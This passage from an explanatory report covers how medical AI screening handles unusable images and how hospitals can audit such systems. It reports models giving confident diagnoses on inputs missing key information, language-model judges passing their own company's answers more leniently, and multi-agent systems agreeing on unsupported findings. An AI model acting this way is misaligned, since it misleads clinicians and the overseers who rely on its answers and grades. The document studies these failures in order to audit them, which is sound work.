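| Third, without drops | 252 | 26 (10%) |
| First with drops | 226 | 161 (71%) |
| Second with drops | 65 | 28 (43%) |
| Third with drops | 37 | 4 (11%) |

Repeating the photograph under the same conditions soon stopped helping, but the first attempt after the drops worked for most of the remaining patients. As with the second view of the wrist, a retake is worth requesting only if it is likely to help. A clinic could reasonably use the drops after two failures. In this trial, that would have given drops to 26 patients who didn't need them and spared 226 others another failed attempt.

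Ten of the 33 patients without a result (30%) had more than mild diabetic eye disease, compared with 24% of those with a result. That difference could be due to chance in a group of only 33, but it gives no reason to assume that patients with failed photographs are healthy.

The trial is old, but its quality check is still relevant. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024) describes a successor system that uses essentially the same check with a cheaper handheld camera.

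### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

A rejected photograph can be a much greater burden when the clinic has no quick way to fix it. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses using Google's eye-screening AI in 11 Thai clinics. The nurses had previously sent their photographs to specialists elsewhere and waited up to ten weeks for an answer, which the AI could in principle give in less than ten minutes.

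Google's medical AI system rejected more than a fifth of the images nurses took, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in *MIT Technology Review*. Google had designed the system to reject images below a quality threshold, and the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or could not easily take time off work.

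The nurses were frustrated, especially when they thought a rejected image showed a healthy eye. Some spent time retaking or editing the image. Editing is risky because brightening a dark photograph might get it past the check without restoring the missing detail. Slow internet connections added to the delays, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

Google changed the procedure during the study. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that eye specialists began to review the rejected images alongside the patients' medical records, instead of automatically seeing every patient in person. A clinician still made the decision, but patients only had to travel if the specialist thought a visit was necessary.

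Unnecessary rejections also occurred in a later study of Thailand's national programme. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports that 31.5% of 7,651 patients were referred because of eye disease, poor vision or ungradable images (those judged too poor to yield a diagnosis). *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence* (Tran, Estevez and colleagues, 2025), a review of this and other studies, notes that the AI overestimated how many images were ungradable. Specialists who checked 602 referred images thought only 64% needed a referral.

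### How many photographs are ungradable

The review covers 18 studies published between 2018 and 2023. Its range of 3% to 24% for ungradable images comes from only three of those studies, and others had higher rates. In a Taiwanese hospital, 31% of photographs were not good enough for analysis, even though a trained technician had taken them in a dark room.

At a German general practice, the AI rejected 36% of the images, while an ophthalmologist rejected 16%. At least 20 of every 100 images, more than half of the AI's rejections, were therefore false abstentions by the ophthalmologist's standard. Counting all reasons for referral, the AI would have referred 41% of the images, compared with 24% for the ophthalmologist.

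Even within one study, the share of patients without a usable photograph depends on whom the researchers count. Sam, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, screened patients at a general outpatient clinic in Liberia with a smartphone-based camera. Operators retook photographs up to twice without drops, then referred the patient to an eye clinic. In the main analysis, 159 of 1,357 patients (12%) had no gradable eye. But the researchers had already excluded 232 other adults whose eyes they could not photograph adequately, mostly because of dense cataracts. Including them raises the figure to 391 of 1,589 adults, or about 25%.

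The failures were also more common among the patients who most needed screening. Of the 80 patients in the main analysis who knew they had diabetes, 28 (35%) had no gradable eye. They were about 15 years older than the average patient, which probably explains some of the difference.

### Poor photographs that pass the check

A low rejection rate may mean that the check is missing bad photographs. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) describes an AI at an Indian health centre that rejected only four of 686 eyes. Human graders found 50 of the 686 ungradable, including 21 with cataracts. The AI's check caught only 8% of those 50, and none of the eyes with cataracts.

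In a Danish study, *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026) tested screening software at ten general practices. The software rejected no images, but two experts who checked them afterwards found 68 (18.6%) ungradable. This counts every image that either expert rejected, so some may have been borderline.

The practice staff had learned to judge the photographs themselves, but they had also heard that the software would catch poor ones. A few relied on the software entirely. The camera displayed each photograph for only two seconds, and staff had to reopen it to look longer. A quality check that doesn't work can therefore be worse than none if it stops people from checking the photographs themselves.

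The Danish software detected 14 of 19 diseased eyes (74%) with all the images included and 12 of 15 (80%) without the ungradable ones. Poor image quality may have caused some of the missed cases, but the difference depends on four eyes, two of which the software detected.

A study in Dominica shows more clearly what can happen when software analyses an unreadable photograph. Kemp, Bascaran and colleagues (2023), in *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy*, used an earlier version of the AI from the Liberian study. The software normally prompts the operator to retake a poor photograph, but it can give a diagnosis for any image. The researchers ran it after the clinics had finished, so nobody saw the prompts.

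The human grader could not read the photographs of either eye for 52 patients. The study's tables show that the AI classified 32 of them as needing referral and cleared the other 20. An operator who saw the prompts might have taken better photographs of some patients. But unless a firm rule stops the AI from answering, patients whose photographs stay unreadable could be sent home with a negative result.

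Photographs can also pass the check and still be too poor for the AI to read correctly. Senthil, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating real-world performance of an automated offline glaucoma AI*, tested a program for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. The program alerted operators to poor images and allowed two retakes before eye drops were used. Only six of 219 patients ended up without a usable image. But the program missed nine patients with definite glaucoma, and the researchers think poor image quality and cataracts may have contributed to five of those errors. They suggest that the quality threshold may need to be stricter. That could prevent some missed cases but also cause more unnecessary rejections like those in Germany and Thailand.

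### Which faults a retake can fix

Tran and colleagues found that cataract or other clouding of the eye reduced image quality in six of the studies they reviewed. Stray light was a problem in three studies, small pupils in two and dirty camera lenses in two. These problems need different responses, and for several of them, retaking the photograph won't help unless something else changes first.

| Cause | Would a plain retake help? | Better response |
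|---|---|---|
| Poor focus or position | Often | Tell the operator what to correct |
| Stray light | Not while the light remains | Darken the room or cover the patient and camera with a cloth |
| Dirty lens | No | Clean it, then check the photographs of earlier patients |
| Small pupils | Sometimes, after a pause | Use eye drops |
| Mild cataract | Sometimes | Use eye drops, then refer if the photograph still fails |
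| Dense cataract | Rarely | Refer the patient |
| Quality threshold too strict | Rarely | Have a specialist review the image |

Waiting between photographs can help because the camera's flash makes the pupils shrink, and the Danish staff had instructions to wait at least 20 seconds. Age also matters because older people tend to have smaller pupils and more cataracts. In one American study in the review, 94% of images from patients under 70 were gradable, compared with 85% from older patients.

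Operator skill may matter less than expected when drops are available. In another American study in the review, most operators at the primary care sites had no experience of eye photography. These sites obtained usable images from 90% of patients on the first attempt and from 97% after using drops where necessary, compared with 98% at eye clinics.

Quality software could help inexperienced operators more by naming the fault. *DeepMonitoring* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does this for smartphone photographs of the cornea, the clear front of the eye. It identifies photographs that are out of focus, too bright, too dark, badly positioned or partly hidden by an eyelid. On 962 test images, it recognised between 90% and 97% of each type of fault. The study used stored photographs, so it doesn't show whether such messages help operators take better ones.

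The same kind of message would help with retinal photographs, but it would also need to identify problems the operator can't correct, such as a dense cataract.

### How exclusions raise the reported accuracy

Most published accuracy figures leave out patients whose photographs could not be graded, although clinics still have to decide how to handle those patients. *From validation to public health impact* (2026) cites a combined analysis of 34 real-world studies, in which AI had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 89% on gradable images.

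Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have eye disease. The photographs of 150 patients are ungradable, including 25 with the disease. Among the patients with gradable photographs, the AI detects the disease in 70 of the 75 who have it and gives false alarms for 62 of the 775 who don't. Its accuracy depends on what happens to the 150 patients with ungradable photographs.

| Treatment of the 150 ungradable patients | Sensitivity | Specificity | Patients referred |
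|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out of the calculation | 70/75 = 93% | 713/775 = 92% | 132 of 850 |
| Send them home | 70/100 = 70% | 838/900 = 93% | 132 of 1,000 |
| Refer them all | 95/100 = 95% | 713/900 = 79% | 282 of 1,000 |

Many studies report the result in the first row, but no clinic can achieve it, because a clinic must still either send the 150 patients home or refer them. If it sends them home, it misses 30 of the 100 diseased patients instead of the five implied by the published figure. If it refers them all, it misses only five but more than doubles its referrals. The extra sensitivity in the last row comes from the eye specialist who examines these patients, not from the AI.

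Suppose the clinic uses drops, which make 90 of the 150 photographs gradable, including 15 from diseased patients. If the AI is as accurate on these as on the others, it finds 14 of the 15 and gives six false alarms. The clinic refers the 60 patients whose photographs still fail, ten of whom have the disease. Sensitivity is then 94% and specificity 87%. The clinic makes 212 referrals instead of 282 but misses one more patient.

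The same calculation changes the results of the IDx-DR trial much less, because few photographs failed. Among patients with a result, the AI detected 173 of 198 diseased patients (87% sensitivity) and cleared 556 of 621 others (90% specificity). If the 33 patients without a result counted as not referred, sensitivity would be 83%. If they all counted as referred, sensitivity would be 88% and specificity 86%. Six attempts and a supply of eye drops helped produce the good results for usable images and also reduced the number of patients those results left out.

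In Liberia, the AI detected 10 of 11 patients with disease that needed a referral, a sensitivity of 91%. But an eye examination later found the disease in another patient, whose photographs had been ungradable. Counting that patient as undetected lowers the sensitivity to 83% (10/12). The sensitivity for everyone who came to be screened could be even lower, because most of the referred patients never had the eye examination.

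### Whether referred patients are seen

Only 218 of the 739 patients referred in Liberia (29.5%) attended the eye clinic. The referrals included people with signs of other eye problems, so we can't tell from this figure how many patients with failed photographs attended. If the same share attended in the 1,000-patient example, a specialist would see only about 28 of the 95 diseased patients the clinic referred. The 95% sensitivity would then be a poor measure of how many people got treatment.

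Immediate results can improve attendance among referred patients. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (2026) cites a trial in Rwanda in which 51.5% of referred patients attended when they got an AI-supported result at once, compared with 39.6% when they had to wait for a human grader. Nearly half of those who got immediate results still did not attend. A patient told only that the photograph failed may feel less urgency than one told that the AI found signs of disease.

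Solving the problem during the first visit is therefore more valuable. If drops are unavailable or do not work, the clinic could send the photograph to a specialist, as in Thailand, and book the eye examination before the patient leaves.

### Guiding the operator during an ultrasound scan

The eye cameras in these studies check a photograph after the operator has taken it. Ultrasound software can help earlier, because the picture changes continuously as the operator moves the probe. It can guide an inexperienced operator towards the right view before anyone attempts a diagnosis.

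*AI-guided DVT diagnosis in primary care* (Nothnagel, Hay and colleagues, 2024) sets out the plan for a British study of this approach in patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis (DVT), a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. A healthcare assistant scans three regions of the upper leg with a handheld probe, following step-by-step instructions from a connected smartphone app called ThinkSono Guidance. The assistant presses on the veins with the probe to check for a clot, because a healthy vein collapses under pressure and one with a clot may not.

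The app then uploads the images for five specialists to review independently. They rate the quality from 1 to 5, where 3 is the minimum for a diagnosis. If the images are good enough, they decide whether the veins collapse normally, may contain a clot or need another scan. Every patient also has a standard scan by a sonographer, who does not know the result of the first scan.

This design separately tests whether the guidance produces adequate images and whether those images lead to the right diagnosis. The researchers plan to report the share of all enrolled patients with adequate images. However, they will calculate the main sensitivity and specificity only for patients with adequate images, which creates the same problem as in eye screening. If one scan in ten were inadequate and specialists found 95% of the clots in the others, they would find only about 86% of all clots from the first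 scan, assuming that clots were equally common in both groups.

The plan also excludes housebound and frail patients, who would benefit most from a scan outside hospital. They may be harder to position and scan, so a smaller share of their images could be adequate. Anyone whose images remain inadequate would still need a standard scan.

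## Methods for auditing a system's behaviour

Studies of similar systems can report very different failure rates because they count different patients and accept different responses. A hospital that audits its own system can avoid this problem by deciding in advance which inputs to test, which responses to accept and how to count the cases the system declines.

### Inputs and acceptable responses

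In the basic test, the auditor keeps the question the same and changes the input. For the wrist program, the auditor would ask whether the patient has a fracture, each time with a different input: a sharp X-ray, no image, the wrong image, a blurred X-ray that radiologists judged ungradable, and an X-ray of a child. Given the sharp X-ray, the program should answer correctly, or hedge if radiologists disagree about the answer. For the other inputs, the acceptable response is the one that could fix the problem, such as requesting the missing image or deferring the child's case to a clinician.

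About half of the sharp X-rays should show a fracture, so a program can't score well by defaulting to "no fracture". The auditor should also remove images without telling the program, because GPT-5.1 behaved differently when researchers told it an image was missing.

The test should cover the whole installed product, including the software that passes images to the model. Leading models detected missing images more often in their makers' chat apps than through programming interfaces, so results for a model alone may not apply to the product. The FDA is considering the same principle for generative AI, including vision-language models. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes an FDA discussion paper that proposes evaluating "the final user-facing device", not the underlying model.

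Clinicians need to check that each altered input no longer contains enough evidence for an answer. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, the researcher deleted the patient descriptions from MedMCQA exam questions, and four models still chose a medical answer 86% to 92% of the time instead of the option for insufficient information. These rates are not clear evidence of failure, because MedMCQA questions are short and the remaining text often still supported an answer.

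### A measure for each behaviour

| Behaviour | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Answering unsupported inputs | Share of unsupported inputs that got a diagnostic answer, hedged or not, for each type of input |
| False abstention | Share of usable inputs that the program declined |
| Hedging | For each phrase, such as "possible fracture", the share of patients who had the finding |
| Requesting | Share of requests that produced the missing evidence, and the accuracy of the answers that followed |
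| Deferring | Share of deferred cases that a clinician decided within a set time, and the error rate of those decisions |

The first two measures should be considered together, because a program that declines every input will never answer an unsupported one. A correct guess on a blank image should still count as an unsupported answer. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test in which AI systems review patients' electronic health records, likewise scores the final verdict separately from the process behind it. Every system tested gave definite verdicts on some cases it should have deferred because evidence was missing or the record was ambiguous.

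The auditor also needs to compare how clinicians handle deferred cases with how they handle such cases without the program. In the respiratory failure experiment, clinicians missed more treatments after a deferral than they did without AI. Counting the cases that reached a clinician would not have shown this.

The auditor should report each measure by site, machine and patient group, with the number of cases in each, because averages can hide a problem with one machine or one group of patients.

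### How many tests to run

Suppose the auditor sends 300 requests with blank images and the program answers none of them. If its true rate of unsupported answers were 1%, the chance of getting no answers in 300 tests would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, but can't conclude that it is zero. When no test produces an unsupported answer, dividing three by the number of tests gives approximately this upper limit.

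Whether a 1% rate of invented reports is acceptable depends on how often images go missing. If a hospital sends the program 50,000 requests a year and 250 arrive without an image, a 1% rate means two or three invented reports a year. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests. Software can easily generate that many blank images, but testing with ungradable X-rays would take much more work because radiologists have to label them.

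Dividing the tests among sites weakens the result for each site. If the system gives no unsupported answers in 60 tests at each of five hospitals, the auditor can rule out a rate above about 5% at any one hospital, compared with 1% across all 300 tests. A single unsupported answer would raise that overall upper limit to about 1.6%.

All this assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the failures that occur in practice. Sending the same blank file with the same question 300 times mostly measures how consistent the program is. The auditor should vary the wording, the body part and the kind of missing file.

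### How the choice of judge changes the result

Free-text answers are hard to grade automatically, so researchers often use one language model to judge another. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, a July 2026 study by the physician Koyar Afrasyab, shows how much the choice of judge can matter. Afrasyab tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash.

In the main test, Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in each of 50 conversations about health. A response failed if it gave a confident, definitive answer instead of acknowledging the gap, hedging or asking a question.

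Another test used multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark. Afrasyab removed either the correct option or the description of the patient, and added an option saying that no other answer was correct or that there was not enough information. The prompt told the models that the added option might be the best choice, which probably made the test easier. On 300 intact questions, the models were right 92% to 96% of the time. The table gives their failure rates after the removals.

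| Model | Half of message removed, judged by GPT-5.5 | Half of message removed, judged by the other three companies' models | Correct option removed | Patient description removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% | 14% | 18% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% | 9% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% | 8% | 13% |

The rankings depend on the kind of test. Opus failed least often in the conversations but most often on the exam questions. Gemini failed most often in the conversations but least often when the correct option was missing. An auditor should therefore test a system in the format that doctors or patients will use.

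#### Models judging their own company's answers

GPT-5.5 came second in the conversations when it was the only judge, but third when the other companies' models judged it. Part of the difference arises because GPT-5.5 passed more answers overall than any other judge. After allowing for this general leniency, it still passed its own answers about 11 percentage points more often than expected.

That gap could be due to chance when GPT-5.5 is considered alone, but across all four models, the tendency to favour their own answers was statistically significant (p = 0.04). Afrasyab compared the real pairing of models and judges with all 24 possible pairings, so the lowest possible p-value was 1/24, or about 0.04. Because the study included only one model per company, it can't distinguish a preference for the same company's models from a preference for a familiar writing style.

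Dropping any one of the four models from the judging panel did not change the ranking. The clearest danger is therefore letting a model be the only judge of its own answers.

#### Comparing the judges with clinicians

Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab also rated 50 of the 200 responses without knowing which model had written them. The clinicians passed 52% and 70% of these 50 responses, while the AI judges passed between 66% and 84%. The failure rate was therefore 48% according to the stricter clinician and 16% according to GPT-5.5.

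All four AI judges were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician. Even among the 31 responses that all four AI judges passed, the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter.

Some of the disagreement came from the test itself. The 50 responses answered 33 shortened messages, and Afrasyab judged that 14 of them could still be answered. Seven were requests for rewriting or paperwork, where medical uncertainty was not the issue. But on the responses where clinical information was clearly missing, the gap between the AI judges and the majority of the human raters was 29 percentage points, compared with 21 overall.

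The clinicians may also have had different policies on how the model should respond. In one conversation, a woman with mild postnatal depression asked for a three-month plan, and GPT-5.5 wrote a full one although the rest of her message was missing. One doctor might want the model to ask more questions first, while another might accept a plan with suitable warnings. The hospital has to choose between these policies before the audit, or the measured failure rate will depend on who grades the answers.

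The study is small, and Afrasyab's company funded it. Afrasyab was also one of the human raters, but the comparison with the stricter clinician does not depend on those ratings. Based on the study, an auditor can reasonably use judges from other companies and have clinicians grade a sample to measure how lenient the judges are. Requiring all the AI judges to agree before a response passes may also help. GPT-5.5 alone passed 17 responses that the stricter clinician rejected, while the unanimous rule passed eight.

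### Auditing systems of several agents

In some medical systems, several AI agents with roles such as radiologist or surgeon discuss a case and agree on an answer. If they all agree that a wrist is broken, the later agents may only have repeated the first one's description of the X-ray, even though the result looks like several independent opinions.

In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025), Zhu, Gu and colleagues examined the agents' discussions as well as their final answers. They ran six medical multi-agent systems on text and image questions, 14,400 cases in total, and a separate AI auditor checked each stage for ten kinds of failure.

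| Stage | Failure | Share of audited cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the case | Stating a fact or visual finding without support | 16.6% |
| Reading the case | Ignoring or misreading the required type of input | 4.6% |
| Discussion | Choosing specialists who do not fit the case | 22.7% |
| Discussion | Giving generic reasoning in a specialist role | 42.7% |
| Discussion | Repeating initial views | 98.4% |
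| Discussion | Leaving a conflict unresolved | 9.3% |
| Decision | Trusting a role instead of checking the evidence | 28.8% |
| Decision | Contradicting an earlier round | 18.5% |
| Decision | Ignoring incompatible reasons for the same answer | 5.5% |
| Decision | Overruling a correct minority | 5.1% |

Repeating an initial view does no harm when the view is right, so the 98.4% mainly shows that discussion adds little independent checking. Unsupported findings are more dangerous. In one pathology case, an agent chose the correct option but mistook a specimen label for a surgical clamp. The other agents built on that description, and they all eventually agreed on a wrong answer.

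More discussion did not fix this. The share of decision steps that relied on an agent's role rose from 35% in the first round to 69% in the third. Some of that rise may be because difficult cases need more rounds.

#### Checking the automated auditor

Zhu and colleagues had medical experts review 200 of the auditor's positive findings and 200 of its negative ones. The experts rejected 48 of the positive findings (24%) and found six failures among the negative ones (3%). The reported sensitivity of 96.5% comes from this balanced sample and would be lower if failures were rare.

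Suppose the auditor flags a failure in 50 of 1,000 cases. At these error rates, about 38 of the flags would be right, and the auditor would miss about 28 failures among the other 950 cases. It would therefore catch only about 58% of the failures (38 of 66). The estimate is rough because it relies on six missed failures, but it shows why experts should also review a large sample of the cases the auditor does not flag.

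Zhu and colleagues advise clinicians to compare the agents' stated findings with the original case and to look at any dissenting views. An auditor could also send the system a blank image, which cannot support an answer, and record whether any agent flags the problem. If one does, the auditor should check whether its warning reaches the final answer.

### Monitoring after launch

Tests before launch can't anticipate every broken connection, new camera or change in patients. The hospital therefore needs a log that proves the model received each image. A record of the upload is not enough, because the software can lose the file afterwards. The log should instead record what reached the model:

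- a code calculated from the image's contents, which can reveal blank files and images sent twice
- the patient's identity according to the request and according to the image file
- the machine, the site and the version of the program
- the time and type of each response
- any retake, together with the image it replaced

#### Changes in the abstention rate

This log makes it easy to track the share of cases that the program declines, and a sudden change in that share is a good reason to investigate. A dirty lens, inexperienced staff, older patients or a software update could all raise it. Breaking the share down by machine and date may help find the cause.

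Small changes in how often a program declines to answer may be noise. If it handles 1,000 X-rays a month and normally declines 5%, chance alone could produce monthly rates between about 3.6% and 6.4%. A stable rate can also hide a serious change. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 X-rays each month are unusable, and the manufacturer updates the program.

| Result | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
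| Unusable X-rays declined | 36 | 16 |
| Usable X-rays declined | 14 | 34 |
| Abstention rate | 5% | 5% |
| Unusable X-rays answered | 4 | 24 |

The abstention rate stays the same, but the number of unsupported answers rises sixfold. A fall in the rate is just as hard to interpret, since it could mean better photographs or a quality check that has stopped working.

#### Reviewing answered and declined cases

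To distinguish these possibilities, clinicians have to review some of the cases that the program answered. In the example, a random sample of 300 answered X-rays would contain about one unusable image before the update and about eight afterwards. Reviewers should judge whether the image is usable before they see the program's answer, so that it does not influence them. They could also review extra cases from new machines or images with low quality scores, but should report these separately because including them would distort the overall rate.

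When the system declines to give an answer, the hospital should record whether and how soon a clinician saw the patient, and what the final diagnosis was. This would reveal problems like the one in Liberia, where fewer than a third of referred patients attended the eye clinic. Without these outcomes, the hospital also cannot include patients with ungradable images in its accuracy figures.

Finally, the hospital can repeat the pre-launch tests at regular intervals and after every update. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) recommends nightly tests, partly to detect changes that a model's supplier makes without warning. Innolitics sells regulatory services to device makers, but nightly testing is sensible for blank images because it takes almost no effort.

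### Binding rules and advice

In the US, whether the FDA requires a plan for monitoring a device's performance depends on how the device reached the market. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, the FDA typically does not require a plan for devices cleared through the 510(k) route, which is for devices similar to one already on sale. It can require one for a new type of device that takes the "de novo" route, or as a condition of premarket approval, which is mainly for the riskiest devices.

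| Rule or document | Status in late 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| FDA requirements for a particular device | Binding | Can include a monitoring plan |
| FDA public summaries | Binding for most authorised devices | Describe the device and the evidence for it |
| FDA lifecycle guidance, January 2025 | Draft advice | Testing, transparency and monitoring |
| FDA guidance on planned changes, August 2025 | Final advice | Updates that the FDA agrees to in advance |
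| FDA discussion paper on generative AI, August 2026 | Questions for comment | Possible tests and monitoring |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding | Manufacturers must monitor their devices after sale |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Not yet in force for medical devices | Include automatic logs |
| American College of Radiology programmes | Voluntary | Good practice and shared monitoring |

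The FDA's draft lifecycle guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, comes closest to the audit described here. According to MedTech Dive, it recommends testing performance in different patient groups and monitoring both inputs and results for changes. It also suggests that public summaries describe the test data and the plans for updating the model. The guidance will still be advisory once it is final. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA aims to finalise it in the 2027 fiscal year.

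An update can alter how often a diagnostic program declines to answer. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers changes that are planned in advance. If the FDA approves such a plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application, but a hospital should still repeat its own tests after each one.

#### The proposals for generative AI

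The FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* covers several of the behaviours in this audit. According to Innolitics, it proposes ten areas for testing. One covers calibration, uncertainty and deferral to clinicians, and another whether a device asks suitable follow-up questions. A device can also fail by refusing too much, and sending every patient to the emergency department counts as harm. The summary of the ten areas does not mention missing or unreadable images, so a manufacturer could conceivably cover all ten without testing for either.

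The paper would also require the grader of the answers to be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer, even if the grader is a language model. That would rule out the arrangement that made GPT-5.5 look better in Afrasyab's study.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before launch in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade and may need new legal powers for some of its monitoring ideas. The trade makes sense for failures that show up only across large numbers of patients, but it makes little sense for missing images, because a manufacturer can run thousands of blank-image tests before any patient is at risk.

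None of this is likely to become policy soon. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments on the paper, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says that formal policy could take months or years.

#### Voluntary programmes and contracts

The American College of Radiology runs two voluntary programmes for hospitals. ARCH-AI recognises sites that follow its recommended practices for using AI, and Assess-AI is a registry that tracks how AI products perform in everyday use. A hospital can use a registry to find out whether an AI product performs differently there than at other sites, which is hard to detect from local data alone.

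Neither programme creates a legal duty for manufacturers, but a hospital can create one in its purchase contract. The contract could require access to the input logs, notice of every update and a maximum rate of unsupported answers in an agreed test.
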